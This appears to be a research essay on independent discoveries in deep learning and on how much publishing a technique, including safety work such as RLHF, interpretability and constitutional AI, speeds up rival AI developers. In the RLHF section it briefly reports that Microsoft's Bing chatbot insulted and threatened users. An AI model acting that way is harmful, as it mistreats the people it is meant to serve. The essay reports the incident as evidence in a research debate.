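The dates of two papers can help distinguish independent discovery from a quick follow-up. A group that reads a preprint can add a citation overnight, but it needs longer to develop a method, run a full set of experiments and write them up. The table uses the date each paper first appeared online.

| Technique | First publication | Twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013, University of Amsterdam | 16 January 2014, DeepMind | 27 days |
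| Flow matching | 7 September 2022, University of Texas at Austin | 30 September, New York University; 6 October, Meta and the Weizmann Institute | 23 and 29 days |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022, Google Research | 2 February 2023, DeepMind | 64 days |
| Stretching rotary embedding | About 20 June 2023, a hobbyist | 27 June 2023, Meta | About a week |
| Block-sparse attention | 16 February 2025, DeepSeek | 18 February 2025, Moonshot | 2 days |

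A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a few numbers, with some randomness, and to generate images from such numbers. The training algorithm can't work out how to adjust a network through a random draw. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling solved this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, as did a team at DeepMind. The network chooses μ and σ, and the noise ε comes from outside it, so the algorithm can adjust μ and σ as usual. Kingma and Welling published first and later added a note that the DeepMind team had worked independently.

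Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an image step by step. In the simplest version, the developer mixes some noise, x₀, with a real image, x₁:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image. The three groups used different mathematics and allowed different kinds of mixture, but other developers could have learned the basic method from any one of their papers.

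A hobbyist who uses the name kaiokendev wanted Meta's LLaMA to handle longer texts. Meta had trained the model on at most 2,048 tokens, and it failed beyond that length because rotary embedding turned the later tokens by angles that had not occurred in training. Kaiokendev divided every position by four, so that a token at position 8,000 got the angle for position 2,000, and then fine-tuned the model briefly. Meta's researchers used the same method to extend LLaMA to 32,768 tokens. They wrote that they had heard about kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper.

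The designs in the two sparse-attention papers both divide a long text into blocks and let each token attend only to the blocks that seem most relevant to it. DeepSeek's version also gives each token a summary of the rest of the text and a full view of the latest tokens. DeepSeek tested its design on a model with 27 billion parameters. Moonshot wrote that it was already using its own design to serve long requests to its Kimi chatbot, so it may have deployed first even though DeepSeek published first.

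### How speculative decoding works

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. This takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the chip could check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. But the model can't write the fifth token until it knows the fourth. Speculative decoding gets around this by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens. Each round has four steps:

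1. The small model drafts γ tokens, for example four. The program records the probability, q, that the small model gave each one.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass and gives its own probability, p, for each token.
3. The program goes through the draft in order and keeps each token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, choosing each possible token with a probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it rejects nothing, it takes one extra token from the large model.

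The small model makes mistakes, but the final text follows exactly the same probabilities as text generated by the large model alone. The table shows an invented example with only three possible words.

| Next word | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and kept | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| rug | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
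| floor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The small model produces "mat" too often, so the program keeps it only five times in six. It produces "floor" too rarely, so the program always keeps it and also replaces every rejected word with it. The resulting word frequencies match the large model's probabilities.

If the program keeps each drafted token with probability α, regardless of the others, the average number of tokens per round is:

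(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, a round produces 3.36 tokens on average. If the small model takes a twentieth as long per token as the large one, a round takes 1.2 times as long as writing one token normally. The text therefore comes out 2.8 times as fast.

Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research reported a speed-up of 2 to 3 times on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind reported 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The DeepMind team wrote that it had developed the same core idea independently. Both papers contain the rule for keeping and replacing tokens, which is the hardest part to arrive at by chance.

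Both teams could draw on a method published in 2018 by Mitchell Stern, Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit, also at Google, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. That method was for models that always choose the most likely token, while the later rule also works when a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do.

### How replaceable is one of a pair?

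In each of these cases, a developer that would have read the second paper anyway learned of the technique between two days and about two months sooner by reading the first. These five cases in eleven years can't show how common twins are, because the sample is small and people remember twins for being striking. The transformer, rotary embedding and FlashAttention have no well-known twins, although other researchers had already published parts of each idea.

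The twins also shared sources. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, notes that an "unlocking idea" sometimes sets off several discoveries at once. In 2013, for example, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers, both made possible by a 2005 breakthrough. In deep learning, kaiokendev and Meta's researchers were both trying to extend LLaMA, which Meta had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 both followed o1. In such cases, removing the earlier work might delay both twins, even though removing one twin would change little. The existence of twins is therefore a poor reason to think that the earlier work was replaceable too.

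Whitty also suggests that twins are less likely when a proof needs "big machinery" that only a small, well-coordinated group can use. Large training runs probably have the same effect in deep learning. Only the block-sparse attention papers clearly come from two separate companies that both trained large language models. The two speculative-decoding teams worked for the same parent company, Alphabet. If the DeepMind team hadn't published, OpenAI would still have learned the method from the Google paper. If Alphabet had kept the method secret, neither paper would have come out, and nobody knows how long OpenAI would have had to wait for a third.

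Someone else's independent discovery of an idea may also be a poor substitute for a working system. Kaiokendev's post was enough for other hobbyists to try the method, but Meta tested it on models with up to 65 billion parameters and on texts four times longer. A company deciding whether to use the method in a product would have learned much more from Meta's paper. The post alone would have given the company the idea a week earlier, but the company would have had to run the larger tests itself.

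A second paper on the same discovery can still be useful. Merton pointed out that an independent discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists more likely to take up the finding. If two groups report the same result within a month, a lab can more easily justify an expensive test.

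## How much does one paper speed up progress?

The time until another group would have published the same idea is only part of what decides how much a paper speeds up a developer. It also matters whether the developer already had the technique, and how much the technique improves its models. A simple formula combines all three:

expected acceleration = p × w × v

Here p is the chance that the developer had not yet validated the technique at scale when the paper came out. If it hadn't, it would have taken an average of w months to find the technique or learn it some other way. Multiplying p by w gives the expected counterfactual acceleration in months. The last term, v, is the technique's value as a share of the efficiency progress developers normally make in a year.

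### What a technique is worth in months

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts that normal progress at about threefold a year. Four gains of 1.32 multiply to about three, so a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.32 is worth a quarter of a year's progress (v = 0.25). In general, a gain of f gives v = log f / log 3.

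Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training computation also grows about fivefold a year, which makes total progress about 15-fold a year. The same technique is worth fewer months of progress by this broader measure. The table applies both measures to the sizes of gain Amodei describes.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Months of efficiency progress (threefold a year) | Months of total progress (15-fold a year) |
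|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 |

### An example with eight developers

Suppose a university group publishes a technique with a gain of 1.32. There are three leading labs, one slightly ahead of the other two, and five followers. Former employees say the front-runner has been using the technique for a year. All the numbers below are invented.

| Developer | Chance it lacked the technique (p) | Wait without the paper, in months (w) | Months earlier (p × w) | Worth (v) | Average lead over a year, in months (p × w × v) |
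|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runner | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Each rival | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Each follower | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The last column shows the average gain over a year. A follower that gets the technique nine months early is three months further along than it would have been, but only for those nine months, because after that it would have had the technique anyway. A three-month gain for nine months out of twelve averages 2.25 months.

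The paper saves the front-runner about two days, so it has hardly any effect on progress measured by the best model anyone has built. It matters a good deal for how many companies can build a model of a given strength, because five companies each get the technique nine months sooner.

Averages also hide some long waits. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups would take to get an AI capability that its developer withholds. If a group's chance of getting it is the same every month, the probability that the group still lacks it after t months is e^(−t/w), where w is the group's average wait in months. With the waits in the table, a follower that lacked the technique would have a 30% chance of still lacking it a year later, compared with 2% for the front-runner. Commey concludes that a release adds most for whoever would otherwise have been slowest to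 find a substitute, provided that everyone can use it equally well.

### Prior use is a clue that others can find it

The front-runner's p in the table is based on the former employees' account, but the table leaves out what that account implies about everyone else. If one lab found the technique by itself, the technique is probably not very hard to find.

Suppose half of all techniques like this one are easy to find and half are hard. By now, a leading lab would have found 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A follower would wait 6 months for an easy one and 14 months for a hard one, which averages to the 10 months in the table. If the front-runner had the technique, the chance that it is an easy one rises from 50% to 75%, and the follower's expected wait falls to 8 months. The chance that a rival lacked it also falls, from 40% to 25%.

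This adjustment should be smaller when finding the technique takes a lot of computation. DeepMind needed more than 400 training runs to correct OpenAI's scaling law, so its success is weak evidence of whether a university would soon have done the same.

### Leaks and staff moves

A developer can also learn a technique from people who already use it. Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, listed the movement of staff and interns as an important way that ideas spread, even when most leading companies still published freely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements may protect specific information but can't stop researchers from taking general know-how to their next employer.

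Important techniques can be especially easy to leak because, unlike a large file of model weights, they can be passed on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, some of whom said that an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

In Commey's model, the rates of different routes to the same knowledge add together. A follower with an expected wait of 8 months has a rate of 1/8 per month. If leaks and new hires alone would bring it the technique after 24 months on average, they add 1/24. The total is 1/6, so the expected wait falls to 6 months.

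| Estimate for each follower | Wait (w) | Months earlier (p × w) | Average lead over a year (p × w × v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Allowing for the front-runner's prior use | 8 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for leaks and staff moves too | 6 | 5.4 | 1.35 |

The paper's effect on followers has shrunk by 40% but is still more than five months. Adding the rates assumes that the routes are independent, which isn't quite right, because one engineer who talks about the technique might give it to several companies at once or prompt someone to publish it.

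Rivals probably benefit from leaks more than followers do, because the people in these histories mostly moved between leading labs. Shlegeris writes that he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. He guesses that working inside a leading company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says company staff he has asked gave similar answers. His guess covers everything relevant to making AI safe, not any one technique. He is also unusually well connected, so a follower in another country would presumably learn of developments later.

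### Learning that something works

The example's three-month wait for the front-runner is reasonable if that lab is still looking for such a technique, but it could be far too short if the lab tried the technique and gave up.

Suppose a lab's small test of a technique showed almost no benefit. A full-size test would cost $2 million, and the technique would save $10 million if it worked. The lab's researchers put the chance of success at 10%, so the expected saving is only $1 million and they sensibly drop the idea. Then a follower publishes results from a large model, and the lab's researchers raise their estimate to 80%. The expected saving is now $8 million, so the test is worth running.

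The lab already knew the idea but might not have returned to it for years. If the front-runner in the example had shelved the technique and would otherwise have left it alone for two years, its expected counterfactual acceleration (p × w) would rise from 0.3 months to 2.4 (0.1 × 24). A paper can therefore speed up a lab that rejected a technique more than a lab that had never heard of it but was likely to find it soon.

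Epoch AI cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs, as an example of a technique whose benefits were easy to miss. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a major concern. As models grew, saving memory became important, and Google used the technique in PaLM. A lab that had dropped it in 2019 would have had good reason to reconsider after reading about PaLM.

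Such techniques also complicate v, because the same paper can be worth more to a developer with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, and suggest that much of the measured progress in efficiency may come from this growth rather than new ideas. A follower with a small budget may get a technique nine months early but gain little until it can afford larger runs.

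In the case of GPT-3, close rivals seem to have lacked conviction more than anything else. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* compares GPT-3 with eight similar models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model but, according to the study, had not realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out.

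Most other developers lacked computing power, and after that, expertise. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, a model about as good as GPT-3 that approved researchers could download. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or $49 million and $6 million with experiments and failed attempts included. Reading OpenAI's papers on the day they appeared would not have brought a group with a $1 million budget any closer to a model like GPT-3. In Commey's terms, a developer that needs several things at once can build the model only when it has the last of them.

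This case therefore partly reversed the worked example's pattern. OpenAI's papers probably helped its two strongest rivals the most, at least at first. Rethink Priorities estimates that without the papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to build a model as capable as GPT-3 or find the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is a researcher's judgement, but one of the few published estimates of w for any major result.

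The study also ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. News that something works can spread without a paper, as it did when OpenAI released o1. A paper that follows such a release should get credit only for what it adds, such as the method.

Different parts of a publication also help different developers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new scientific insight to matter most to highly capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Those groups could write the code from the paper, so publishing the code mainly helps less skilled ones. Trained weights help groups that can't afford the training run. The values of p, w and v can therefore differ between parts of the same release, even for one developer.

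### One paper and the whole field

Adding up the effects of a field's papers can give a badly wrong estimate of what the whole field contributes when the papers are substitutes for one another.

Suppose ten groups are looking for the same technique, and each would take 30 months on average to find and publish it. If they work independently and at a steady rate, the first paper should appear after 3 months on average. If one group decides not to publish, the expected wait for a paper from the other nine is 3.3 months. The delay is only about ten days, so any one group's decision makes almost no difference on its own.

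If all ten groups keep the technique secret, the follower has to find it alone. If that also takes 30 months on average, the delay is 27 months. Adding up the ten groups' separate effects would have given only 3.3 months, about an eighth of that. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider what the whole field should do.

They also recommend judging a paper by the line of research that may follow from it. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, some critics said this was unnecessary because the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Later models soon began to be easier to steer. An estimate based only on GPT-2's abilities would have missed what other researchers could build from it.

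A rule requiring every developer to publish can also change how much research companies do. Bostrom pointed out that each developer would profit less from its discoveries and might invest less in making them, but researchers would waste less effort duplicating each other's work. He couldn't say which effect would be larger. One lab that chooses to publish more doesn't reduce its rivals' incentives in the same way, so he thought its choice would plausibly speed up progress, though probably only modestly.

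### Do leaders hurry when followers catch up?

The formula treats each developer separately, but a paper that helps followers may also change what the front-runner does. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", The Hill reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. In the worked example, the paper gave the front-runner about two days of progress. If the smaller gap also led the front-runner to release its next model two weeks earlier, that indirect effect would be about seven times as large.

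A company can release a model sooner without building it sooner, though. Shlegeris thinks competition has mostly shortened the time companies hold on to finished models, and OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months now, as it did with GPT-4. The public would get such a model earlier, but the company might have reached that capability no sooner and done less testing.

Bostrom worried about this kind of pressure at a more dangerous stage. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a very powerful system safe after finishing the rest of the work. It can wait if it has a large lead. But if openness has given several competitors nearly the same abilities, waiting may let a less careful one take the lead.

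Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes instead that complete openness would slow labs to the pace they would choose if they decided together. He models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Each would also bear all the danger that its own research added, because that research would advance every lab's models.

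In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same progress takes 69 months at the coordinated pace. But the 18 months is an assumption borrowed from a published scenario, and Gan fits the strength of the competition to the racing labs' assumed research spending.

Gan also notes that, in practice, releases come late, leave some research private, and reach foreign rivals. A single paper is even further from his ideal case. It can narrow the gap between labs without reducing the reward for winning, which is closer to what Bostrom feared. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when more labs join, so a paper that turns a follower into a serious contender could speed up the others.

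### Which inputs can anyone measure?

| Input | What outsiders can observe | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a developer lacked the technique (p) | Its releases, and the design of its open-weight models | What it tested or used in private |
| Wait without the paper (w) | Gaps between independent papers | When the developer would have had the technique otherwise |
| Worth (v) | Gains in controlled tests, mostly on small models | Gains in a frontier model that already has many other improvements |
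| Leaks and staff moves | Who changed employer, and when | What they told their new colleagues |
| Pressure on leaders | Announced changes to release plans | Whether a paper caused them |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a technique stays valuable to the lab that has it, which depends partly on when someone else finds it. They say shelf life ranges from weeks to years, but don't estimate it for any particular technique.

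Uncertainties in the inputs also multiply. For a typical follower, p might reasonably lie between 0.7 and 1, and v between 0.1 and 0.4. If the wait, w, has the range that Rethink Priorities gave for GPT-3, from 1 to 18 months, the paper's effect is between two days and seven months of progress. Most of that hundredfold range comes from the wait. Someone with full access to a lab's records could determine p, but not how long the lab would have waited without the paper.

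## Does prior use lower the capabilities cost of a safety paper?

Researchers who want to publish a safety technique can seldom tell how long other developers would have waited for it. They may also worry about its capabilities cost, which is the harm, if any, that safety research does by making AI systems more capable sooner. Prior use seems to offer a way around the problem:

1. A leading lab probably has the technique already.
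2. Leading labs set the pace of AI progress.
3. Publishing the technique will therefore speed up progress very little.

The first premise is uncertain. Leading labs may already have been using between two and seven (22% to 78%) of the nine well-known techniques that outsiders or followers published. Many safety researchers also work at leading labs, and the premise is true of their papers but doesn't help them decide whether to publish. Anthropic, for example, already has every technique it publishes, so it needs to know whether OpenAI and Google have the technique too.

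The second premise is roughly right for harms that depend on when someone first builds a very powerful system, but wrong for harms that depend on how many developers can build a system of a given strength, such as cyberattacks that use open-weight models. Developers behind the leading labs matter most for the second kind of harm, and they are also the most likely to lack the technique.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A paper can persuade a lab to return to an idea it had shelved, or help someone invent a technique that no lab has.

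### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Preference training (RLHF) is the main test case, because people worried about AI safety did much of the work on it and ChatGPT then made it famous. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Two months after ChatGPT's release, he explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) why he still thought the work had been worthwhile.

He meant RLHF to be a first step towards studying ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge, for example by having two systems debate each other. Like RLHF, such methods rely on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on these was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people would start on the harder problems.

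Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the capabilities cost was small. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. OpenAI's customers already preferred its tuned models in early 2022, when it was still tuning them by imitation, which gives this some support. He also thought that other people would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable, and that if safety researchers had avoided making models useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in it more abruptly.

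In a footnote he added later, he guessed his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The figures are consistent, because 0.3% of three years is about three days.

In a separate forum comment, he made a similar estimate for safety research in general. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about advancing capabilities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guessed that adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by about 3%, because of crowding and because computing power matters so much. (This is equivalent to progress growing as the 0.31 power of the number of researchers, so doubling the number would speed up progress by only 24%.) He expected a smaller effect from safety researchers because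 they aren't trying to speed up progress. He called this a rough argument and said that people should look at the facts of each case.

This estimate doesn't depend on prior use. It is also an average, which can hide a few papers with large effects. If 1,000 safety papers a year speed up progress by 1%, or 3.65 days, the average is about five minutes per paper. But if one of them accounts for half the total, that paper alone speeds up progress by nearly two days. Researchers can't tell from the average whether their own paper has such a large effect.

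### Did RLHF turn language models into products?

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that it mattered more that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, that OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

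Their estimates were closer than this suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano said he would probably agree. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) one to four weeks closer. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards building such systems.

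They disagreed more about RLHF's share of this effect. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would make it responsible for at least four to eight weeks of the effect. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations, which would leave RLHF with very little credit.

The best evidence comes from comparing text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned by imitation, with its RLHF successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. These may overstate the benefit of RLHF because, as other commenters noted, OpenAI could have changed the training data at the same time.

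Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for insulting and threatening users. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and that its behaviour showed how hard it was to make a viable product that way. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about its training. Another commenter blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF.

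Christiano and Habryka could both be right if RLHF improves typical answers only a little but prevents many of the worst ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst answers.

They may also have meant different things by "capabilities". *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an outside researcher's reaction to OpenAI's paper, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a far smaller model had matched GPT-3. But that result was based on which answers people preferred, so it would count for much less if capability meant what an expert could get a model to do with enough effort.

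It is also hard to say who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka argued that Anthropic was the only lab besides OpenAI with its own RLHF system, and that it had many of the same people. DeepMind had one too, but a former OpenAI researcher worked on it. But Böhm and colleagues, who were not at any of these labs, had used human ratings to train a summariser. So the idea would probably have appeared anyway, though a large company might have taken longer to build a chatbot with it.

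Most of the capabilities cost that Habryka and Christiano were estimating came from releasing a product. Few companies copied the published methods until ChatGPT became popular. Anthropic's RLHF paper had been public for more than seven months when ChatGPT started a race. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was roughly six months.

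### When safety researchers created the prior use

By January 2022, OpenAI had validated RLHF at scale. A safety researcher elsewhere who published a similar method that spring could fairly have said that OpenAI already had it. But OpenAI had it largely because its own safety staff had been developing it since 2017. OpenAI's prior use may be a reasonable defense of the later paper, but it would be circular to defend the original research that way.

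Suppose a lab's safety team develops a technique in three steps and publishes a paper after each one, and that without this research the lab would have developed the technique 18 months later. The lab learns nothing from the papers, because it already has each step when the paper comes out, but the research still gave it the technique 18 months sooner. Prior use is therefore relevant when deciding whether to publish a paper, but the decision to do the research has to be judged against what would have happened without it.

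The same problem may apply to GPT-3. Amodei said in a podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that RLHF hadn't worked on a model as small as GPT-1, and that he and his colleagues built GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study it at a larger scale. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, one called RLHF "the whole reason" for scaling up the models. Another said OpenAI's safety team had done the scaling work, partly because they thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Nick Joseph, who leads model training at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that this early work on scaling laws "somewhat led to GPT-3".

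Anthropic's leaders have an interest in presenting their most commercially important work as safety research. But the story is also awkward for them, because critics can use it to argue that safety research sped up the AI race. It is probably also incomplete. As a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, Alec Radford had developed GPT-1 at OpenAI without any connection to safety. The company had other reasons to build a larger version.

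If studying RLHF was the main reason for building GPT-3, Christiano's estimate of a few days looks much too low. Rethink Priorities thought OpenAI's papers had saved other developers six months, and some of that time would then be attributable to RLHF research.

Christiano's estimate of less than 1% covers only the side effects of safety research. It leaves out GPT-3 because he treats safety-minded researchers' help in training large language models as deliberate capabilities work. He thinks this help is the best argument against their influence. Critics want to include GPT-3 and the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, in which people worried about AI safety had a large part. If these are included, the safety community's share of progress is surely far above 1%, because the two companies have built many of the leading models.

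The narrower count is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish an ordinary safety paper, because such a paper is unlikely to lead to a new AI company. But the wider count is fairer for judging how the safety community as a whole has affected the pace of AI.

### Induction heads and new architectures

In March 2022, Anthropic published research on induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes "Okafor" more likely. Anthropic's researchers argued that this mechanism might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The work was interpretability research, meant to explain what happens inside a model, and it didn't include a method for building a better one.

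Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used these findings to design H3, a possible replacement for most of a transformer's attention. Tri Dao had also led the work on FlashAttention. H3 is a state space model, a type of network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. The basic equations are:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the memory and yᵢ is the output. Training sets the values of A, B, C and D. The computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, while attention requires computation that grows with the square of the length. But state space models were worse than transformers at language, and the researchers wanted to know why.

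Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks related to Anthropic's research. In the induction task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the text. In associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and had to answer 2 when it saw "a" again. The older state space models did badly, so the researchers concluded that the models couldn't reliably remember what had followed a particular token or compare tokens in different places.

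H3 adds both abilities. One part of its memory holds the last few tokens. When the model reads "2", this part still contains "a", and multiplying the two signals stores the "2" in a longer-lasting memory. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2".

The table shows the scores on both tasks and the results on web text for larger models, which have about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

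| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces, another older design | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. But when the models had two attention layers, H3 was only 0.2 points better than the older design. The insight from interpretability therefore helped much less if a developer was willing to keep a few attention layers.

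Fu and colleagues took a diagnosis rather than a design from Anthropic's paper. They might have reached that diagnosis without the paper, since they credit associative recall to a different source. *Hyena*, a successor published in February 2023, gives Anthropic's paper more credit, listing it among the work without which Hyena would not have been possible. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites the induction-heads paper along with H3 and Hyena.

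The largest H3 model had only 2.7 billion parameters, but the research continued. In December 2023, Dao and Albert Gu published Mamba, which simplified H3's design, and tested it on an induction task. AI21 Labs and others later combined Mamba layers with attention in open-weight models. No leading lab appears to have confirmed using H3, Hyena or Mamba in one of its main models. The capabilities cost of Anthropic's paper therefore looks small so far, though a leading lab could be using such a design secretly.

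Prior use would not have helped predict this. Anthropic had its explanation of induction heads before publishing it, but H3 didn't exist yet, so nobody could have checked whether a leading lab was already using H3. For research that explains how models work, much of the possible capabilities cost comes from techniques that other people invent later.

A new idea may help a field with few promising ideas much more than a field that already has many. This possibility weakens the argument, made by some safety researchers, that interpretability helps capabilities more than safety because far more people work on capabilities.

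### Can researchers rely on prior use?

An outside researcher usually can't check whether a lab has a technique. In the podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, the interviewer asked Amodei why Claude was so good at writing code, and he replied that Anthropic didn't really talk about that externally. Friends at a lab may hint at whether it has a technique, but they can be wrong about other companies.

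Researchers also have a motive to assume that labs already use a technique, because publishing helps their careers. They can guard against this bias by first assuming that no lab has the technique. If the paper still looks worth publishing, they don't need to determine whether a lab already uses it. Otherwise, they could ask someone who gains nothing from the paper to judge the evidence of prior use.

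Followers may gain from a paper even if every leading lab already has the technique. This matters less if the technique helps only in enormous training runs, because many followers lack the computing power to use it. That wouldn't have applied to RLHF, which took little computation. A better reason to worry less about followers' gains is that their models also need to be safe, so the paper may make those models less dangerous as well as more useful.

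Prior use reduces a paper's safety benefit too. A lab that already has a safety technique won't become any safer by reading about it. Suppose a paper would do B units of good and C units of harm if the labs lacked the technique, and the chance that they already have it is q. The expected net benefit is:

(1 − q) × (B − C)

If B is 4, C is 10 and q is 0.8, the result is −1.2 instead of −6, so publishing still does net harm, but less of it. Prior use could make publishing worthwhile only if it reduced the harm more than the benefit.

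Prior use can lower a paper's expected harm without lowering its benefit if labs were already using only the part that improves capabilities. Suppose a paper describes a way to make chatbots more accurate and a way to detect when they deceive users. Labs may well have found the first already, because customers complain about errors, but have done less work on the second. If the 80% chance of prior use applies only to the first, the expected harm falls from 10 to 2 and the benefit stays at 4, so publishing would do more good than harm.

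Publishing a safety paper still has some benefits even if the leading labs already know everything in it. Outside researchers can look for flaws in a published method and build on it, which they can't do if it stays inside a company. Keeping safety research private could therefore slow that research considerably, even if it also slowed capabilities a little.

### The case of constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, is a useful test. The developer writes a list of principles and has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers, then has an AI system choose the less harmful of two answers and trains a reward model on those choices. In their recorded conversation, Anthropic's co-founders said that the first versions were quite complicated. They simplified the method by relying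 on language models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions well.

Constitutional AI had some commercial value, because AI judgements could replace the human comparisons Anthropic had been collecting for harmfulness. Amodei has said that Anthropic lets other companies copy its interpretability research even though the research sometimes has commercial advantages, and he put constitutional AI in the same category.

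The table lists the conditions under which prior use would have greatly reduced the capabilities cost of publishing, and how far the case met each one.

| Condition | Constitutional AI in December 2022 |
|---|---|
| There is good evidence that the other leading labs had validated the technique at scale. | Not met. OpenAI revealed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had judged answers during its own training, but not when this began. DeepMind's Sparrow had written rules, but people judged whether it broke them. |
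| Those labs would have had it without the same group's earlier safety research. | Doubtful. Anthropic's founders had helped to develop preference training at OpenAI. |
| Followers can't use it, or their progress matters little for the harm in question. | Not met for long. Meta shared LLaMA with researchers two months later, which gave many of them a good base model. |
| The paper gives other developers little new evidence or understanding to build on. | Not met. Anthropic showed that the method worked in a model with 52 billion parameters. |
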